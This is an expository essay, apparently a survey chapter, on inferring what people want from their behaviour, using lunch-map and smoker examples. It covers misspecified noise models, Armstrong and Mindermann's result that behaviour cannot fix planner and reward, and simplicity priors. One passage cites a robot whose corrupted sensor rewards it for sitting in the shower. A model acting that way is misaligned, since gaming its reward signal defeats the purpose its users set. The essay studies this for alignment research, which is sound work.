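The lower row adds a potential of 300 at the corner to the upper row. The bonus for reaching the corner and the penalty for leaving it cancel at the assumed discount but not at her real one, where the shaped reward function ranks the donut shop above the café. A smaller error in the discount would need a larger potential to produce this ranking, but some potential always suffices.

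In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct discounts to give similar rankings, but the later theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed. Still, any sensible prior would rule out the shaped reward function, in which the woman loses 291 by arriving at lunch. If potentials can't exceed 20, a discount error of 0.01 changes the value of the café route by at most 0.2, far too little to reverse the ranking. An error of 0.4 could change it by as much as 8. The practical danger therefore depends on how wrong the discount is and how extreme the allowed rewards are. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the reward functions could help, if the true one is within the limits. They also note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so large errors are a realistic worry.

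Assuming the wrong transitions distorts the inferred reward in a similar way. Suppose the woman boards a bus that stops at the café half the time and at the donut shop the other half. Her choice depends only on the average value of the two meals, so she would act the same if they were worth 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. A system that assumes the bus always goes to the café will value the café meal at 5 in both cases. The relevant transitions are the ones a person plans with, so a system that assumed the Lunar Lander players understood the physics would be misled, because they seemed to expect a slower game. The theorem again applies however small the error in the assumed transitions.

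### Why a wrong β is harmless in theory and harmful in experiments

Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating β led to worse results. In theory, however, a wrong β does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Part of the explanation is the amount of data. The theorem assumes that the system has the exact probability of every action in every state, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' system had five pieces of feedback, so few that one mistake could dominate.

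But more data helps only if the system is free to rescale the rewards. Suppose it must choose between the true reward function, under which the café is better by 2.1, and another under which the donut shop is better by 0.1. It assumes a β of 5 when the woman's true β is 1, and over 100 lunches she goes to the café 89 times and the donut shop 11 times. With a β of 5, the true reward function gives each donut lunch a probability of about 1 in 36,000. Under the other reward function she is nearly indifferent, so neither choice is very unlikely. The system therefore favours the wrong candidate by more than ten billion to one, and further lunches only make it more certain. If the candidates had included a reward function under which the café is better by 0.42, the system would have chosen that one and got the ranking right.

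Finite data therefore probably doesn't fully explain the harm. Ghosal and colleagues' system chose among candidate reward functions, and a limited range of scales among them may have contributed. The theorem also assumes a single β for all states. If the woman chooses jobs more carefully than lunches, no single rescaling corrects for both.

Limited data is a further problem even when β is right. Skalse and Abate prove that for the Boltzmann model, and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the reward function. The woman goes to the café 50.25% of the time if she prefers it by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if she prefers the donut shop by 0.01. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take about 150,000 lunches. Under their distance measure, mistaking one preference for the other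 is the worst possible error, because the two rankings are opposites, but in terms of regret she loses only 0.01 per lunch. Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, because a reward function can meet the minimum through a large part that doesn't affect her choices, while the part that does affect them stays small.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also start with a worst case. They describe the reward function by a few numbers θ and measure the inference error by the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, an arbitrarily small difference between the demonstrator and the assumed model can lead to more than half the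 largest possible error. This can happen with any dataset, even when the demonstrator's most likely actions are exactly those in the data.

Suppose a demonstrator sets a dial between 0 and 1. She likes low settings but greatly overrates a tiny interval at the top. The interval is so narrow that she behaves almost exactly like an ordinary person who likes low settings. But if the system sees her choose 1 once, it concludes that she likes high settings. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions.

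Their main theorem says that, under two conditions,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real behaviour and what the noise model predicts for someone with her true reward function, averaged over the states she visits. It is zero when the two match. The conditions are that a single θ fits the data best, and that the fit worsens at a minimum rate, set by c, as θ moves away from it. The system picks the θ that fits best under its model, and the true θ can fit worse by at most D. If the fit worsens quickly, the true θ must therefore be close to the one the system picks.

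The bound is more useful when c is larger. For a Boltzmann choice between two meals with β = 1, where θ is the gap between their values, c is the smallest value of P(café) × P(donut shop) over all the gaps under consideration. If the gap is at most 2.1 in either direction, c is about 0.097, and a D of 0.01 limits the error in the gap to about 0.45. If gaps of up to 8 are possible, the limit rises to 7.7, which is almost no limit, because people's behaviour barely changes with the size of the gap when their choices are nearly certain.

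The theorem also doesn't help the system that watches the woman eat donuts at two lunches out of three. Her true gap is 2.1 in favour of the café, but the system, using the Boltzmann model, infers a gap of 0.69 in favour of the donut shop, an error of 2.8. D is 0.88 in this case, so the bound on the error is 4.3. A strong temptation makes the error in the noise model large, and the theorem guarantees only that small errors do limited harm.

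The conditions do not always hold, either. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where going up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is then equally good evidence for both ranges. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a single best-fitting reward function, and that the distance between two values of θ can be a poor guide to whether they rank policies similarly.

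These objections explain how the two pairs of results can both be true. Hong and colleagues prove that an error in the discount factor causes at most a proportional error in the noise model's predictions, and hence in θ, while Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the discount can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The cases where this happens rely on potential shaping, which the condition of a single best fit excludes. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore the relevant one when a designer has good reason to describe what someone wants with a few numbers that behaviour can determine, and Skalse and Abate's is when the reward could be almost any function of states and actions. Hong and colleagues' bound is loose, however. For the lunch map with discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a D of about 33, when the actual figure is about 0.0004.

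Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that typical errors are much smaller than the bounds allow. In grid worlds, the demonstrator could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3, and the system had to infer the value of the goal. They made the demonstrator either short-sighted or too confident that her moves would succeed. In a version of Lunar Lander, where the system had to infer the location of the landing pad, they used demonstrators who misjudged the craft's response to its engines or were still learning the game. In all these tests, small errors in the noise model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

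They then collected landings from ten people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The resulting policy often crashed before reaching the pad, apparently because people didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers used this policy as the demonstrator and gave the system a noise model that mixed the same policy with near-perfect play. As they raised the policy's share of the mixture, the inferred location of the pad became steadily more accurate.

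This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The system had to infer only one number, and its noise model improved by moving straight towards the correct answer. Real improvements are more piecemeal. A researcher might add a model of temptation but leave out false beliefs. If two errors partly cancel, correcting only one can make the inference worse, as in the example of the nine lunches.

### What a correctly modelled bias can reveal

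In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about what she wants than a perfect one, if the system knows the bias. A perfect planner on the lunch map walks to the café whether the meal is worth 8 or 80. A Boltzmann-rational planner with a β of 1 goes there 57% of the time if the meal is worth 8 and 89% if it is worth 10, so how often she makes the mistake of going elsewhere shows how much she likes the meal.

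Chan and colleagues tested this on 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, and gave the system the correct noise model each time. With enough data, for at least one setting of every kind except loss aversion, the system inferred the reward better than it did from a perfect planner. Extreme settings often made inference worse, as with the woman who looks only one step ahead.

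In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the system had to work out which of four reward functions its driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward function, and the geometric mean of the probability the system gave the right answer stayed at 25%, no better than a guess. It rose to 50% with drivers who planned only three steps ahead. Of these drivers, only those who cared a great deal about speed swerved off the road to overtake.

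The benefit can disappear if the system gets the bias wrong. When it treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior, because it became confident in the wrong reward function. But knowing the type of bias was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, even if the system got its strength wrong. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, such as steep discounting for a fixed horizon, also did less harm than assuming no short-sightedness.

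All the demonstrators were simulated, and each had a single bias that the researchers specified. Real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described. The results support the effort to model biases, but they don't show that anyone can yet model a real person's biases well enough to benefit from doing so. The paper also suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their bias is at least known.

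### Mistaking a demonstration for a lesson

People who know that a system is learning from them may change their behaviour to teach it. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator, who does what she wants, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A teaching demonstrator always takes the grass, to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

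Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes a literal demonstrator, it raises that probability to two thirds. If it assumes a teacher, it becomes certain. That certainty is unfounded if the demonstrator was literal and just happened to take the pavement. If the robot instead mistakes a teacher for a literal demonstrator, it is only less sure than it could be.

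Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. By definition, a literal robot does at least as well with a literal demonstrator as a robot that expects teaching does. Also by definition, a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal demonstrator. So a literal robot paired with a teacher always does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching but is paired with a literal demonstrator. The proof still holds when people teach imperfectly, as long as a literal robot does no worse with their teaching than with literal demonstrations.

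They checked this against an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid to a goal, crossing tiles of three colours that could each be safe or dangerous. In half of the conditions, people were asked only to score points, and in the other half they were also told that a learner would see their path and that they would earn the learner's points too. As the theorem predicts, a robot that assumed people were teaching when they were not did worse than a robot that took teachers literally. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the one that assumed teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant.

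One reason is that people told to teach don't always do so. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that the mixture doesn't capture. They then gave the robot a noise model in which people switch between literal and teaching actions. This model predicted people's paths far better than either pure model, but the robot's inferences about which tiles were safe did not improve.

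## Why behaviour alone cannot select a noise model

Noise models can predict exactly the same behaviour while implying completely different things about what the person wants. Statisticians often choose between models by checking which predicts best, but this method cannot distinguish between such noise models, however many records of the person's behaviour a system has. The system could therefore still choose a wrong noise model, which can do a lot of damage.

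### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty by assuming away the practical ones. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it gives the system a table that no real system will ever have, but he considers even this version far from solved.

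The table covers even experiments that nobody has run, and it includes what the person would say if someone asked her what she wants. But it doesn't mark which of her actions and answers are mistakes.

Accuracy, the usual standard for comparing models in most of machine learning, gives no guidance here because the table is already perfectly accurate. A system that follows the table will do exactly what the person would have done, including her errors. To do better than she does, the system needs a model of her errors, because only that can specify which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to correct. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

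Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but doubts they are adequate for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain is optimised for doesn't help, because the most likely answer is reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's wants. Progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

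### A planner for every reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a formal version of the difficulty. Their system knows the demonstrator's policy π in full, as well as how the environment works, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It looks for a decomposition of the policy, which is a planner p and a reward function R such that

p(R) = π

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies this equation. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is.

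On the lunch map, this planner describes a woman who walks to the café purely out of habit. She would take the same route if she loved donuts or hated vegetables, so her walk is no evidence about what she likes. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function, and it can rule out a planner only if no reward function would make that planner produce the behaviour.

This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity a perfect demonstrator leaves. If the woman is known to always choose the best action, a system can narrow down her reward function by watching her in towns with different maps. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that new environments need not help when her rationality is unknown. A planner that returns her actual behaviour in every town is compatible with every reward function.

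They call their own proof trivial. We can dismiss such a silly planner, like the planner that always takes the worse option, only because of what we already believe about people. Whether a general preference for simple explanations could exclude the silly planners without any such belief is a separate question. Excluding them would still leave many sensible planners that conflict with each other.

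### Half of the worst possible regret

When a system can't find out what someone wants, acting cautiously is a limited safeguard against serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which concerns machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot stands in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any fault is possible, the robot can't conclude that it should leave the shower and bake cakes, because the reading for cakes might be the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a similar signal, a corrupted version of the best policy.

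The theorem states that whatever policy the system follows, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image −R. The best policy under R is the worst under −R, and the other way round, so for any policy

regret under R + regret under −R = highest value under R − lowest value under R

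The right-hand side is the worst possible regret under R. Two numbers with that sum can't both be less than half of it. Choosing the R with the largest difference between its best and worst policies gives the bound.

On the lunch map, the café route is worth 7.1 and the donut shop 5, so the mirror image gives them values of −7.1 and −5. A system that sends the woman to the café has a regret of 0 under the original rewards and 2.1 under the mirror image. If it tosses a coin, it has a regret of 1.05 under both, which is half of 2.1. A system that had never seen her could do the same, so without assumptions about her planner, even a complete record of her behaviour doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

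*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that this can happen even with few possible reward functions. Suppose there are two places, and the system knows that one of them is rewarding but not which. Its best worst-case strategy is to alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable reward whichever place is rewarding.

The bound limits what can be guaranteed and doesn't predict how badly a system will do. A system that assigns −R a very low probability, as most people would for the woman at the café, can be expected to do much better than a coin toss. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising and take it as a reason to state precisely how the observed signal relates to the true reward. For a system that learns from people, that means stating a noise model.

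### Three explanations of a smoker

The ambiguity matters more because it affects the kinds of model that psychologists and economists use, and not only absurd planners. For example, the behaviour of a daily smoker like the one Evans and colleagues mention has at least three ordinary explanations. He may like smoking, he may be giving in to temptation, or he may not know how harmful it is.

To compare these explanations, suppose each day's smoking gives him some immediate pleasure and is certain to do some damage to his health nine months later. Abstaining is worth 0. The numbers are made up, and the example treats each day separately, so it leaves out how addiction builds up. In all three cases he follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to how valuable smoking seems to him.

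| Smoker | Pleasure | Damage | How he weighs the damage | Value of smoking as he sees it | Value with full weight on the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 13 | −10 | In full | 13 − 10 = 3 | 3 |
| Tempted | 4 | −10 | Divides it by 1 + 9, because it is nine months away | 4 − 1 = 3 | −6 |
| Misinformed | 4 | −10 | Thinks it has a 10% chance of happening | 4 − 1 = 3 | −6 |

The tempted smoker discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 and time in months, and the other two don't discount. In every row, smoking seems better than abstaining by 3, so he smokes on a given day with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or 95.3%.

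A helpful system should treat these men differently. It should leave the contented smoker alone, since taking away his cigarettes would make him worse off by 3 on each day he would have smoked. It should tell the misinformed smoker the facts. The tempted smoker already knows them, so repeating them wouldn't help, but he might welcome someone who kept cigarettes out of his reach. The tempted and misinformed smokers have the same reward function, so a system that had somehow learned the rewards without the noise model could infer that both would be better off quitting, but it couldn't determine how to help each of them.

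The usual statistical tools can't choose between the explanations:

- **Likelihood.** This is the probability that a model assigns to the data. All three explanations assign 95.3% to each day on which he smokes and 4.7% to each day on which he doesn't, so they give any record of his days exactly the same likelihood. If a Bayesian system starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third, it will end there too.
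- **Cross-validation.** Here the system fits each model to part of the record and tests its predictions on the rest. The three explanations make identical predictions for the remaining days, so they get identical scores.
- **More data.** Ten thousand more days would confirm that he smokes about 95% of the time, which the explanations already agree on.

### Observations that could separate them

Observing the man in different situations is more useful than observing him on more ordinary days. Someone could give him convincing evidence of the damage, or ask him to make a binding decision now about whether he will smoke on a certain day a year from now. The table shows how often he would choose to smoke under each explanation.

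| Smoker | Ordinary day | After learning the facts | Choosing a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Tempted | 95% | 95% | 46% |
| Misinformed | 95% | 0.2% | 95% |

Learning the facts changes only the misinformed smoker's choice, because he then values smoking at 4 − 10 = −6. Only the tempted smoker chooses differently when he has to choose in advance. The pleasure is then 12 months away and the damage 21, so he compares 4/13 with 10/22 and prefers to abstain, but only slightly, because the delays make both amounts seem small. Together, the two experiments distinguish all three explanations.

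Economists have faced the same choice with real smokers. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's "rational addiction" model, people know that cigarettes are addictive and smoke because the pleasure outweighs every drawback, including future addiction. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) tested whether smokers look ahead at all. They used birth records, which state how much each mother smoked, to measure smoking between the date an American state passed a cigarette tax increase and the date it took effect. Smoking fell once an increase had been announced, before the price changed, which rules out models in which smokers ignore the future.

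Smokers' responses to prices don't rule out temptation. Gruber and Köszegi built a version of the model in which smokers discount the future inconsistently, and its predictions about those responses were so close to the consistent version's that their data couldn't distinguish the two. But the two versions imply very different taxes. If smokers are consistent, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they are even modestly inconsistent, the best tax can be at least a dollar a pack higher, because it also protects smokers from themselves. To argue for the inconsistent version, Gruber and Köszegi had to use other evidence, including psychological experiments, smokers' failure to quit when they say they want to, and the demand for devices that help them quit.

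Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021) tried to distinguish consistent smokers from Naive ones, who don't foresee their own temptation, by estimating a more general equation. On data from Russian smokers, their test did not reject consistent discounting. This is weak evidence that these smokers were free of temptation, and the test depends on the assumed form of the smokers' preferences.

New kinds of observation can rule out particular explanations, but Theorem 1 also applies to the larger set of behaviour that includes them. Suppose the man is asked a year ahead and chooses to smoke 46% of the time. That fits the tempted smoker, but it also fits a man who gets a pleasure of 13 from smoking and, when he plans a year ahead, imagines that it will be only 9.85. In that case his advance choice would be the mistake and his daily smoking would be sensible, so a system that held him to his plan would make him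 worse off.

Refusing to commit in advance is no clearer. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices can't reveal what makes people better off even if people never make mistakes, because someone's well-being may depend on the options she had as well as on what she chose. Their deliberately extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death, but would be happiest if death were her only option. In symbols, with the available options after the bar:

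u(death | death only) > u(cake | cake or death) > u(death | cake or death)

Asking her to choose between having both options and having only death doesn't reveal this. She dislikes having any way to avoid death, and the question itself gives her one, so she takes the option with cake.

More realistically, a person might enjoy life on a farm where nobody can smoke, but feel humiliated by having decided to go there. He never signs up, so his behaviour matches that of someone who is happy to smoke, though he would be better off if the farm were imposed on him. Kőszegi and Rabin don't think such cases undermine most of economics. Common sense rules out the person who prefers death, and in many applications we can reasonably assume that rejected options don't matter. But that assumption, like those that separate the three smokers, has to come from outside the record of choices, for example from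 measures of happiness.

### Ambiguity with a known noise model

Econometricians, including John Rust in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, proved related results much earlier. Their results hold even when the demonstrator follows a form of the Boltzmann rule exactly and the researcher knows the noise model, the transitions and the discount factor. In Kang's statement of the result, two reward functions then produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping, which made the woman at lunch appear to love standing on the corner. This ambiguity remains however much data the researcher collects in one environment.

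Rawat and Rust give a striking example. For any policy in this setting, the reward function

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s)

fits the behaviour perfectly. Applied to the smoker, it gives −0.05 for smoking and −3.05 for abstaining. It describes a man who never has anything to look forward to and is mildly penalised for his usual behaviour and heavily penalised for anything else. Such a description is useless for predicting what he would do if the consequences of smoking changed.

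Yet this problem is milder than the one in Theorem 1, because a researcher who knows β can still invert the Boltzmann formula to get the difference in value between any two actions in the same state. For the smoker, every reward function that fits the behaviour gives a difference of 3, but the behaviour doesn't determine how much of that value comes at once and how much comes later. When the noise model is unknown, even the sign of the difference is undetermined, since smoking is worth 3 to the contented smoker and −6 to the others when the damage is given its full weight.

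The econometric ambiguity also has a standard remedy, which is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Behaviour then determines all the other rewards. Kang calls this a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous". The two views are compatible because a model with the wrong anchor still fits perfectly and predicts correctly in the original environment, but can predict wrongly when the environment changes.

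Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a researcher can recover a person's rewards up to a constant by observing her in two environments with sufficiently different transitions. They also cite work showing that some predictions about new policies are the same for every reward function that fits. Both findings rely on knowing how the person turns rewards into behaviour. If that is also uncertain, her behaviour may differ between environments because of what she wants or because her bias works differently in the new setting.

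### Hume's gap between is and ought

David Hume observed that statements about what is the case never imply, on their own, a statement about what ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of this problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026; first posted in 2025) applies the argument to every method that trains AI on records of human choices. Someone who chooses one answer over another may be expressing a deep ethical commitment or a passing whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options or trying to influence the AI. The record is the same in each case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity, because what someone chose is logically distinct from what they ought to choose.

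This reading is only partly right. Theorem 1 contains nothing about what ought to be. The same proof shows that a thermometer reading is compatible with any temperature if the thermometer might be stuck, which is not an ethical problem. Spizzirri's explanations also differ on matters of fact. Whether someone misunderstood the options is a fact about her, and explaining them and asking her again would often reveal it. Likewise, the misinformed smoker has a false belief whether or not his smoking reveals it. Such facts can be hard to establish, but Hume's argument gives no reason to think that establishing them is impossible.

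The tempted smoker is a better example of Hume's gap. As with the gym membership, a system that knew exactly how he discounts would still have to choose a discount for judging his options. Smoking is worth 3 to him on the day, but its value is negative when judged a year ahead or without discounting, and no further fact about him determines which valuation a helper should serve. He may say that he sides with his long-term view, but we would still have to decide that his words count for more than his actions. Even if he had only one valuation, it wouldn't follow that a system ought to satisfy it, since his smoke may harm other people.

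Spizzirri argues that having a system assume a normative framework and use data only to fill in the details would move the gap rather than close it. In his view, assuming that a person's values take the form of a utility function, which ranks all outcomes on one scale, is already a normative commitment. He also thinks the existence of objective moral facts would not be enough, since we would still need a way to tell whether a record of behaviour reflected them.

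The objection is correct that a normative conclusion needs a normative premise, but Hume's argument doesn't show that every such premise is arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann draw the same limited conclusion. A doctor who helps a patient to quit smoking relies on a normative premise, and few people object. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, even though Theorem 1 applies to them too. They must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Agreement doesn't prove that these assumptions are right, because people who share a culture may share its errors about what others want.

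## Why preferring simple explanations does not select one either

Scientists often have to choose between explanations that fit their data equally well, and they usually take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this habit, Occam's razor, does not rule out absurd planners, such as one that returns the same behaviour whatever the person wants. Occam's razor does work against most other impossibility results of this kind.

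### How simplicity usually helps

Theorem 1, by which any reward function fits any behaviour, resembles the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. In a well-known version from 1996, David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they haven't seen, on average over every possible problem. If the answers are yes or no, each algorithm gets half of them right on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) traces this result to the averaging, which treats every possible pattern as equally likely. The past then carries no information about the future, so even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

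Their remedy is to give simple patterns a higher prior probability. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. If K(x) is the complexity of x in bits, the prior is roughly

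P(x) ∝ 2^(−K(x))

Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand. No program can calculate K(x) for every x, so a real system could only approximate this prior. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an ideal system that could use the exact prior would conclude.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm does better than chance under a prior that favours simplicity, though they call this result "extremely weak". Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the prior suits real data. At most one random string in 512 can be described in at least ten fewer bits than its own length, but ordinary datasets compress a great deal. Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Networks designed for photographs could learn from tables of airline delays rearranged as images, and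 language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences even before training.

In these cases, later data can correct a bad choice because the competing explanations make different predictions, but competing decompositions of a complete policy always make the same predictions, so no later data can distinguish them.

### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" decompositions, which fit any policy π but are useless as accounts of what someone wants. Two of them use a greedy planner and a reward function R_π. The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to whatever action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

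| Planner | Reward function | The person it describes | What a system maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Acts from habit and wants nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Greedy | R_π | Wants to do exactly what she does | Whatever she would have done, mistakes included |
| Greedy in reverse: takes the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | Hates everything she does and does it for that reason | Anything except what she would have done |

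Suppose the woman on the lunch map always walks to the café. R_π gives 1 for walking from home to the corner and 0 for entering the donut shop, so the greedy planner goes to the corner and then, in the same way, to the café. If we reverse the signs of both the reward and the planner, walking to the corner gets −1 and entering the donut shop gets 0, but the planner now picks the lowest reward, so it still goes to the corner.

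### Why the degenerate pairs are so simple

The argument has two steps. The first is that no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. Anyone who has a program for a planner p and a reward function R can obtain the policy with one more instruction, which applies p to R. For some small constant a,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

The second step is that a program for the policy needs only a short addition to become a degenerate pair. For the first pair, the addition is "ignore the reward and run π", together with a reward of zero. For the second, it is "return 1 if this is the action π takes, and otherwise 0", together with a loop that finds the highest reward. The third needs two more minus signs. If b is the longest of these additions,

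K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, including the simplest one, so the degenerate pairs are within a + b bits of the simplest. The constants a and b don't grow with the complexity of the person, so if the policy took a billion bits to write down, the additions might still take only a hundred.

Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Proposition 7. They call a programming language "c-reasonable" if turning any pair into a degenerate one, or reversing both its signs, adds at most c bits. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair. The proof is sound but short, because the result follows almost directly from the definition. They argue separately that c is small in ordinary languages, on the grounds that each operation needs few instructions.

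Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. The planner that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as π. The greedy planner is slower because it has to run π once for each available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a version that reads the reward function's program, recognises π inside it and runs π only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still admit a mixture that uses the first pair in some states and the second in the rest.

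### A twin with the opposite wants

The degenerate pairs contain no psychology, so a researcher might hope to exclude them by requiring a realistic planner. A second result starts from the realistic pair itself. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do:

−p(R) = p(−R)

If −p receives −R, the two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

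Every pair (p, R) has a twin (−p, −R) that produces the same behaviour from opposite preferences. The tempted smoker, for example, gets a pleasure of 4 from smoking and suffers damage of 10 nine months later. His twin gets −4 from smoking and values the later damage at +10, but plans so perversely that he smokes on the same 95.3% of days. A system that inferred the first man's preferences would help him quit, whereas one that inferred the twin's would keep him supplied with cigarettes.

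By Proposition 8, the twin has nearly the same complexity as the original. Reversing the signs adds at most c bits, and reversing them again restores the original, so neither can be more than c bits longer than the other. The twin also keeps every detail of the original, so however carefully a researcher models temptation and false beliefs, the improved model has an equally improved twin.

### What a few bits are worth

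An explanation and its twin can have nearly the same complexity and still differ greatly in probability. If the twin needs 5 more bits, the prior favours the original by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. In a language that uses 8 bits per character, two extra minus signs would add 16 bits and make the odds 65,536 to 1.

Even weak odds would be enough for a system that had only these two candidates and averaged over them. At 32 to 1, the average reward function is

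(32R − R) / 33 ≈ 0.94R

which ranks all policies exactly as R does. The same is true whenever the original is more probable than the twin, so Proposition 8 doesn't show that a simplicity prior would lead a system to do the opposite of what people want.

Which twin is shorter depends on the language they are written in. Control engineers often describe a task by costs to minimise. In a language built for them, the shortest search command might find the lowest value, so the twin of the sensible pair could be the shorter one. A system that treated the second half of that twin as what the person wants would then try to maximise the costs. A designer can avoid this by choosing a language in which maximising is shorter to write than minimising, but the designer has then supplied the assumption that people pursue what they want.

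Averaging also changes how worrying the degenerate pairs are. A reward function of zero adds nothing to the average, however probable it is. If the sensible pair is 100 bits longer than the greedy one, and R_π is somewhat more probable than −R_π, then R_π dominates the average. (Armstrong and Mindermann limit all rewards to between −1 and 1, so large rewards can't offset the sensible reward function's low probability.) A system using this average would do whatever the person would have done, including going to the donut shop because of the smell. A system that took the shortest pair instead could end up with any of the three degenerate pairs.

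### The choice of programming language

Complexity always depends on a language, but changing the language can change it only by a limited amount. A program in one general-purpose language can be run in another by putting a translator in front of it, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most roughly the length of a translator. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives Lisp and Python as an example and notes that this constant bound may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

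That is reasonable if the goal is prediction. If two languages' measures of complexity differ by at most c bits, switching languages can change the prior odds between two explanations by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million if c is 10. But an ideal predictor's total error has an upper bound that grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the true explanation, as Li and Teng (2026) note in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Switching languages therefore adds only a fixed amount to this bound, however long the predictor runs, so data eventually outweigh a bad prior.

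Data can't correct a bad prior over decompositions. If a language makes one pair a million times as probable as another at the start, that ratio will be the same after a lifetime of observation. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0" and all others are extremely long. They exclude such languages from their results as unreasonable, but what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

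Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found a similar contrast between predicting and acting. Changing the language adds only a constant number of prediction errors. But for an agent that chooses its own actions, they construct a language that makes one world very probable, in which any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward for ever. As long as the policy earns a tolerable reward, the agent never departs from it and so never discovers that it is not in that world.

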